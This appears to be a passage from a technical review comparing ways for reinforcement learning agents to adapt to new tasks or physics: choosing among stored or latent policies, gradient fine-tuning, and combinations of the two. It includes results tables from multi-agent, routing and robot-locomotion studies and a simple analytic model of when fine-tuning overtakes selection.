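With 30 seconds and 64 parallel attempts, COMPASS did best with all three training algorithms, and repeated sampling beat fine-tuning. The best strategy for each task scored 45% higher on average than the best single attempt. The largest gain was 126%, from 0.394 to 0.892 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the hard version of the biggest warehouse.

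The researchers then used Sable to test every strategy for up to 300 seconds, with between 4 and 256 parallel attempts. On the eight hardest tasks, COMPASS did best in almost every case. Fine-tuning beat it slightly on the smaller circuit board, and tree search beat it in some warehouses when there were fewer than ten parallel attempts and less than 100 seconds. Tree search also did best on one of the nine easier tasks, a StarCraft battle. Across the eight hardest tasks combined, fine-tuning needed at least 64 parallel attempts and the full 300 seconds to clearly beat repeated sampling.

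### Why fine-tuning fell behind

Updating the weights takes time that the other strategies use for more attempts. The table shows how many attempts each strategy completed in 300 seconds with 64 running in parallel.

| Task | Repeated sampling | Fine-tuning | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit board, 10 agents | 138,624 | 115,392 | 131,456 |
| Circuit board, 23 agents | 27,648 | 16,592 | 27,456 |
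| Large warehouse, 4 agents | 30,336 | 13,376 | 30,464 |
| Large warehouse, 8 agents | 17,984 | 11,136 | 17,280 |

Fine-tuning did best on the ten-agent circuit board, where it made only 17% fewer attempts than repeated sampling and had about 1,800 batches to learn from. In the large warehouse with four agents, it made 56% fewer attempts and had 209 batches. This may explain part of the difference in its results between the two tasks.

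Chalumeau and colleagues also point to noisy gradients from small batches and to local optima, where every small change to the policy makes it worse. Larger batches give less noisy gradient estimates, which fits the improvement at 64 parallel attempts. Most of the Sable policies have around 390,000 weights, so fine-tuning searches a far larger space than COMPASS, which searches over only 16 numbers.

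They give two further reasons for COMPASS's lead. Its training rewards the best of several attempts, while the other policies learned to do well in one. Its latent space also contains policies that behave differently, so it explores more widely than a single policy with some randomness in its actions. COMPASS received another 100 million training steps to build that space. The original policies had already stopped improving, so the extra steps probably mostly added diversity, but a deployment that can't run them would not get the same result.

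We can infer little from these results about a damaged robot that has only ten trials. The smallest budget in the study, 30 seconds with four attempts running in parallel, still allowed between 112 and 1,060 attempts. The simulators gave exact scores, and every strategy returned the best solution it had found. Returning the best solution works for a circuit board, because the manufacturer needs only one good layout, but not for a robot that has to keep walking. Chalumeau and colleagues left tests outside the training distribution to future work.

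### Problems unlike those in training

The original COMPASS experiments of 2023 did include such tests, on problems larger than those in training. COMPASS beat fine-tuning at every size. The results were closer between fine-tuning and a fixed set of 16 or 32 policies. The table shows how much worse each method's solutions were than a conventional solver's.

| Problem | Training size | Test size | Fixed set | Fine-tuning |
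|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 100 cities | 125 | 0.050% | 0.238% |
| Round trip | 100 cities | 150 | 0.141% | 0.363% |
| Round trip | 100 cities | 200 | 1.007% | 0.672% |
| Delivery routes | 100 customers | 125 | 0.276% | 0.146% |
| Delivery routes | 100 customers | 150 | 1.044% | 0.528% |
| Factory schedule | 10 jobs, 10 machines | 10 jobs, 10 machines | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Factory schedule | 10 jobs, 10 machines | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 8.6% | 9.0% |
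| Factory schedule | 10 jobs, 10 machines | 20 jobs, 15 machines | 11.2% | 11.3% |

Fine-tuning does better relative to a fixed set of policies as problems differ more from those in training. For round trips, fine-tuning overtakes the fixed set between 150 and 200 cities. For delivery routes, it is already ahead at 125 customers. For factory schedules, the fixed set's lead shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.1.

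On the distorted problems, however, COMPASS kept its lead over fine-tuning at all nine strengths of distortion, and the lead was larger than on the bigger problems. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because fine-tuning changes a list of numbers for every city, so it has more numbers to adjust when a problem has more cities.

The scoring method also affects the comparison. On round trips of 150 cities, fine-tuning soon produced a policy whose average route was better than the fixed set's. The fixed set still found the best single route because its results varied more. Fine-tuning would have won if the score had been the average return of the final policy, as it is for few-shot robustness.

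A larger budget can reverse the ranking even when the problems don't change. Chalumeau, Shabe and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Enhanced Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, trained and tested policies on problems with 500 stops. On delivery routes, COMPASS was 0.287% worse than the conventional solver after 25,000 attempts, and fine-tuning was 0.525% worse. After 100,000 attempts, COMPASS was 0.133% worse and fine-tuning was 0.120% better. Those 100,000 attempts took 36 minutes with fine-tuning and 25 with COMPASS, so fine-tuning would have overtaken COMPASS later if both had been given equal time. On round trips of 500 cities, COMPASS was still ahead of fine-tuning after 100,000 attempts.

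### Forty-two trials or none

An agent that infers its new conditions while it moves needs no trial episodes. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, compared two such methods with SO-CMA, which used 42 trial episodes to search for the best latent input. SO-CMA tested seven candidates in each of six rounds, running each candidate once.

One of the two methods was RMA. The other was their own, LDG, in which an encoder compresses the last 50 states and actions into a latent input $z$ of three to five numbers. Unlike RMA, LDG can train without the true physical settings and only needs to know which stretches of movement came from the same physics. For two such stretches $i$ and $j$, it minimises

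$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\lambda)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\lambda)},$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two latent inputs and $\lambda$ is a constant. The loss is small when $z_i$ is close to $z_j$ and far from the latent inputs of the other stretches. Movement under similar physics should then produce similar latent inputs, so a small change in the physics causes only a small change in the policy. Xu and colleagues prove that their upper limit on the lost return is lower when the encoder is less sensitive to such changes.

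The tests changed the robot's mass or joint damping, which were constant during training. They also rescaled the physics by up to 10% every 200 steps. A separate test switched off one motor after 200 steps and counted only the reward after that. The table gives average returns over five training runs. The last column shows results for a policy that was trained with domain randomisation and does not adapt.

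| Robot and change | SO-CMA, 42 trials | RMA | LDG | No adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half the mass | 1,121 | 3,092 | 3,154 | 778 |
| Hopper, twice the mass | 402 | 563 | 1,349 | 809 |
| Hopper, varying physics | 420 | 3,089 | 3,294 | 2,701 |
| Hopper, motor off | 432 | 394 | 596 | 182 |
| Walker, damping × 0.3 | 4,214 | 4,117 | 5,342 | 4,734 |
| Walker, damping × 2.2 | 271 | 4,096 | 5,349 | 4,651 |
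| Walker, varying physics | 649 | 4,062 | 5,293 | 3,351 |
| Walker, motor off | 504 | 292 | 952 | 739 |
| Half-cheetah, half the mass | 5,442 | 7,123 | 5,999 | 5,375 |
| Half-cheetah, twice the mass | 2,965 | 5,615 | 5,284 | 3,705 |
| Half-cheetah, varying physics | 5,574 | 9,121 | 7,849 | 5,769 |
| Half-cheetah, motor off | 2,542 | 2,862 | 2,071 | 1,593 |
| Ant, damping × 0.3 | 4,131 | 1,567 | 4,797 | 3,443 |
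| Ant, damping × 2.2 | 4,963 | 666 | 4,789 | 4,228 |
| Ant, varying physics | 4,787 | 623 | 3,462 | 2,044 |
| Ant, motor off | 356 | 72 | 1,003 | 1,533 |

LDG beat SO-CMA's search in 13 of the 16 tests without using any trial episodes, but it also trained its policy differently. Comparing SO-CMA with RMA is cleaner because both use RMA's latent space. RMA won nine of the 16 tests and SO-CMA won seven. On the ant, RMA's estimates were useless and SO-CMA did far better in every test, presumably because it measured each candidate's actual return.

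Some of SO-CMA's failures seem specific to its search method. When the walker's damping rose to 2.2 times normal, the search ended with a return of 271, while RMA reached 4,096 in the same latent space. SO-CMA also did worse than RMA on three of the four robots under physics from the training range. CMA-ES has only six rounds to adapt its search, and running each candidate once makes the ranking noisy. With five unknown settings, the Gaussian-process search of Semage and colleagues beat a randomised policy in about half as many trials.

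The tests with varying physics and a motor that stops partway also put the search at a disadvantage, because it must choose one latent input for the whole episode. Xu and colleagues instead argue that the search fails with the dead motor because no combination of the trained physical settings corresponds to a broken joint. A test with the motor dead from the first step would show which explanation is right.

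### When fine-tuning overtakes selection

A simple model shows how the ranking depends on the budget. Performance is the share of the gap between the original policy (0) and a specialist (1) that a method recovers.

Suppose the agent has $m$ stored policies whose true scores in the changed environment have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the noise in a single episode has standard deviation $\sigma$. If it divides $k$ trials equally among them and keeps the one with the best average, its expected score is

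$$S(k) = \mu + e_m\, \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + m\sigma^2/k}},$$

where $e_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ standard normal draws. With more trials, the score approaches $c = \mu + e_m \tau$, the expected score of the best stored policy, and stops there.

For fine-tuning, assume that the first updates lower the score by $d$, and that the policy then approaches a final score $a$ at a steady rate:

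$$A(k) = a - (a + d)\, e^{-k/T}.$$

Every $T$ episodes, the remaining gap to $a$ shrinks by 63%.

Suppose there are five stored policies with $\mu = 0.25$, $\tau = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, so $c$ is about 0.6. Suppose also that fine-tuning has $d = 0.2$, $a = 0.9$ and $T = 100$. These values are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| Trial episodes | Selection | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
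| 5 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

Selection gets most of its benefit from the first five episodes. Fine-tuning needs 20 episodes just to get back to where it started. Because selection is almost flat by the time the two curves meet, setting $A(k)$ equal to $c$ gives a good estimate of the crossing point:

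$$k^* \approx T \ln \frac{a + d}{a - c} = 100 \ln \frac{1.1}{0.3} \approx 130.$$

If the best stored policy is at least as good as the one fine-tuning eventually reaches, the curves never cross. The next table shows the effect of changing one part of the example at a time.

| Situation | New values | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| Better policy set | $c = 0.8$ | 240 episodes |
| Worse policy set | $c = 0.3$ | 61 episodes |
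| Change that defeats almost every stored policy | $c = 0.1$ | 32 episodes |
| The same, but fine-tuning is three times slower | $c = 0.1$, $T = 300$ | 96 episodes |
| Change that does a fifth of the harm | $d = 1$ | 185 episodes |
| Twice the noise in each return | $\sigma = 0.6$, $T = 400$ | 520 episodes |

A large change makes the stored policies worse, which moves the crossing point earlier. It can also make the robot fall so often that it learns slowly, and this moves the crossing point later. The experiments on pushes and failing motors measured only the first effect. A small change leaves less return to recover, so the same temporary drop during fine-tuning is a larger share of that return. This is why $d$ rises to 1 in the table.

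Noise harms fine-tuning more than selection in this model. Doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the variance of a gradient estimate, so fine-tuning needs up to four times as many episodes to average out the noise. The same doubling lowers selection's score after 20 trials only from 0.56 to 0.50. A critic would weaken this effect because it learns from single steps rather than whole returns. TEMPO needed only about twelve episodes' worth of data on a real robot, so $T$ can be much smaller than 100 in favourable cases.

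Latent search can raise $c$ because it has more policies to choose from, but it needs more trials to find the good ones. If its best policy is close to what fine-tuning could achieve, fine-tuning may need a very long time to overtake it. This may explain why COMPASS stayed ahead at almost every budget in the grid on the 17 team tasks.

### Selecting first, then fine-tuning

An agent can also start with selection and fine-tune the winner. If $s$ selection trials find a policy with score $w$, and fine-tuning this policy causes the same drop and leads to the same final score, the model gives

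$$C(k) = a - (a + d - w)\, e^{-(k-s)/T}.$$

In the example, the agent finds a policy that scores 0.56 after 20 trials. Selecting a policy and then fine-tuning it reaches 0.66 after 100 episodes in total, compared with 0.59 for selection alone and 0.50 for fine-tuning alone. After 50 episodes, the combined method scores 0.50 and is still recovering from the drop, so with that budget the agent would do better to use the selected policy without fine-tuning it.

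Selecting first beats fine-tuning from the start when it saves more fine-tuning than it costs:

$$T \ln \frac{a+d}{a+d-w} > s.$$

It uses 20 episodes and saves 71 when $w = 0.56$, but it saves fewer than ten when $w = 0.1$, so the agent should skip it in that case.

In *DEFT*, Adebola, Sharma and Shivakumar (2022) tested several such combinations. They trained policies side by side with PPO and gave each a bonus when its actions differed from another policy's in the same state. A simulated ant that could earn reward by running in any direction learned four behaviours, including running in circles. A simulated walker used its legs differently under each of two policies. The ant then had to run diagonally or through a simple maze, and the walker had to walk on a floor with much less friction.

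The first combination was a controller that learned to choose one of the stored policies at every step. With the stored policies frozen, it learned to steer the ant diagonally but did worse than fine-tuning the policies individually. On the slippery floor, it never exceeded a return of 400. When the stored policies could also change, the walker passed a return of 1,000 after about 110 rounds of training, compared with about 150 for ordinary fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning reached a higher final return. The controller kept switching between policies very quickly, which suggests that it had not learned when each was useful.

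A second method trains a new policy $\pi'$ and keeps it close to whichever stored policy already acts most like it:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \rho\, \min_j d(\pi', \pi_j).$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $d$ measures the difference in actions, and $\rho$ sets how strongly the stored policy guides the new one. If the ant starts to drift left, the stored policy that runs left becomes its teacher. Picking a teacher requires no separate trials, and the teacher can change during training.

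On the diagonal task, this method did about as well as fine-tuning all four policies and keeping the best. In the maze, Adebola and colleagues started the new policy from each of the four stored ones in turn. The method did much better than plain fine-tuning from two of these and about equally well from the other two. On the slippery floor it gave no advantage, which they attribute to the stored policies having no behaviour useful there. The evidence is thin, since some curves average only two runs and the method works well only with a suitable $\rho$.

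They also suggest fine-tuning every stored policy in parallel and keeping the one that learns fastest. Their ant policies differed considerably in how well they fine-tuned, so the policy with the highest return at first may not be the best one to train. But a single robot has to divide its episodes among the policies. With five policies and 100 episodes, each gets 20, which in the example is only enough to recover from the initial drop. This approach suits a simulator or a fleet of robots better than a single robot.

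Later work on route planning gives stronger evidence for combining the two. Chalumeau and colleagues' 2024 method, MEMENTO, stores every earlier attempt at a problem. When the policy reaches a customer, a small trained network looks up which stops the policy chose from there before and how good the complete routes were, then adjusts the probability of each possible next stop. The weights stay fixed during the search. On its own, this learned update beat gradient fine-tuning on all eight sets of problems with 100 to 200 stops.

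In the combined version, COMPASS searches its latent space alone for the first half of the budget. MEMENTO then starts adjusting the policies COMPASS found, although MEMENTO's network was trained with a different policy. The table shows the gap to the conventional solver on delivery routes, where a negative number means a better solution than the solver's.

| Customers | COMPASS alone | COMPASS, then MEMENTO as well |
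|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.019% | −0.082% |
| 125 | 0.064% | −0.041% |
| 150 | 0.485% | 0.336% |
| 200 | 2.098% | 1.808% |
| 500, after 25,000 attempts | 0.287% | 0.215% |
| 500, after 100,000 attempts | 0.133% | 0.059% |

The combination was better every time, but at 500 customers and 100,000 attempts, gradient fine-tuning of a single policy still beat it, at −0.120%. The adaptation always started halfway through, but the model suggests that the best time to start depends on how soon the search levels off, which the agent can observe during the search.

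The combination has also worked in robotic assembly. *SRSA* (2025) describes a method that retrieves a stored skill relevant to a new task and fine-tunes it. This gave a better start and faster learning than fine-tuning one general policy, which could solve a varied but limited set of tasks with an average success rate above 80%. The general policy also has a larger network, which may partly explain why it adapts more slowly. Skills retrieved only by the shape of the parts adapted less efficiently than those from the full retrieval method, so the choice of starting policy mattered even with fine-tuning.

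A diverse set of policies is not always the best preparation for fine-tuning. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) trained a network called ULEE to improve over several episodes in the same environment by using its memory instead of updating its weights. A second network proposed practice goals, and training favoured goals that were neither easy nor impossible for the agent after it had time to adapt. In grid worlds with new goals, rules and room layouts, ULEE did better than DIAYN pretraining, both with a few episodes of experience and as a starting point for longer fine-tuning. However, DIAYN represents policy sets poorly here because it trains without a task reward, whereas ULEE practised adapting to goals throughout.
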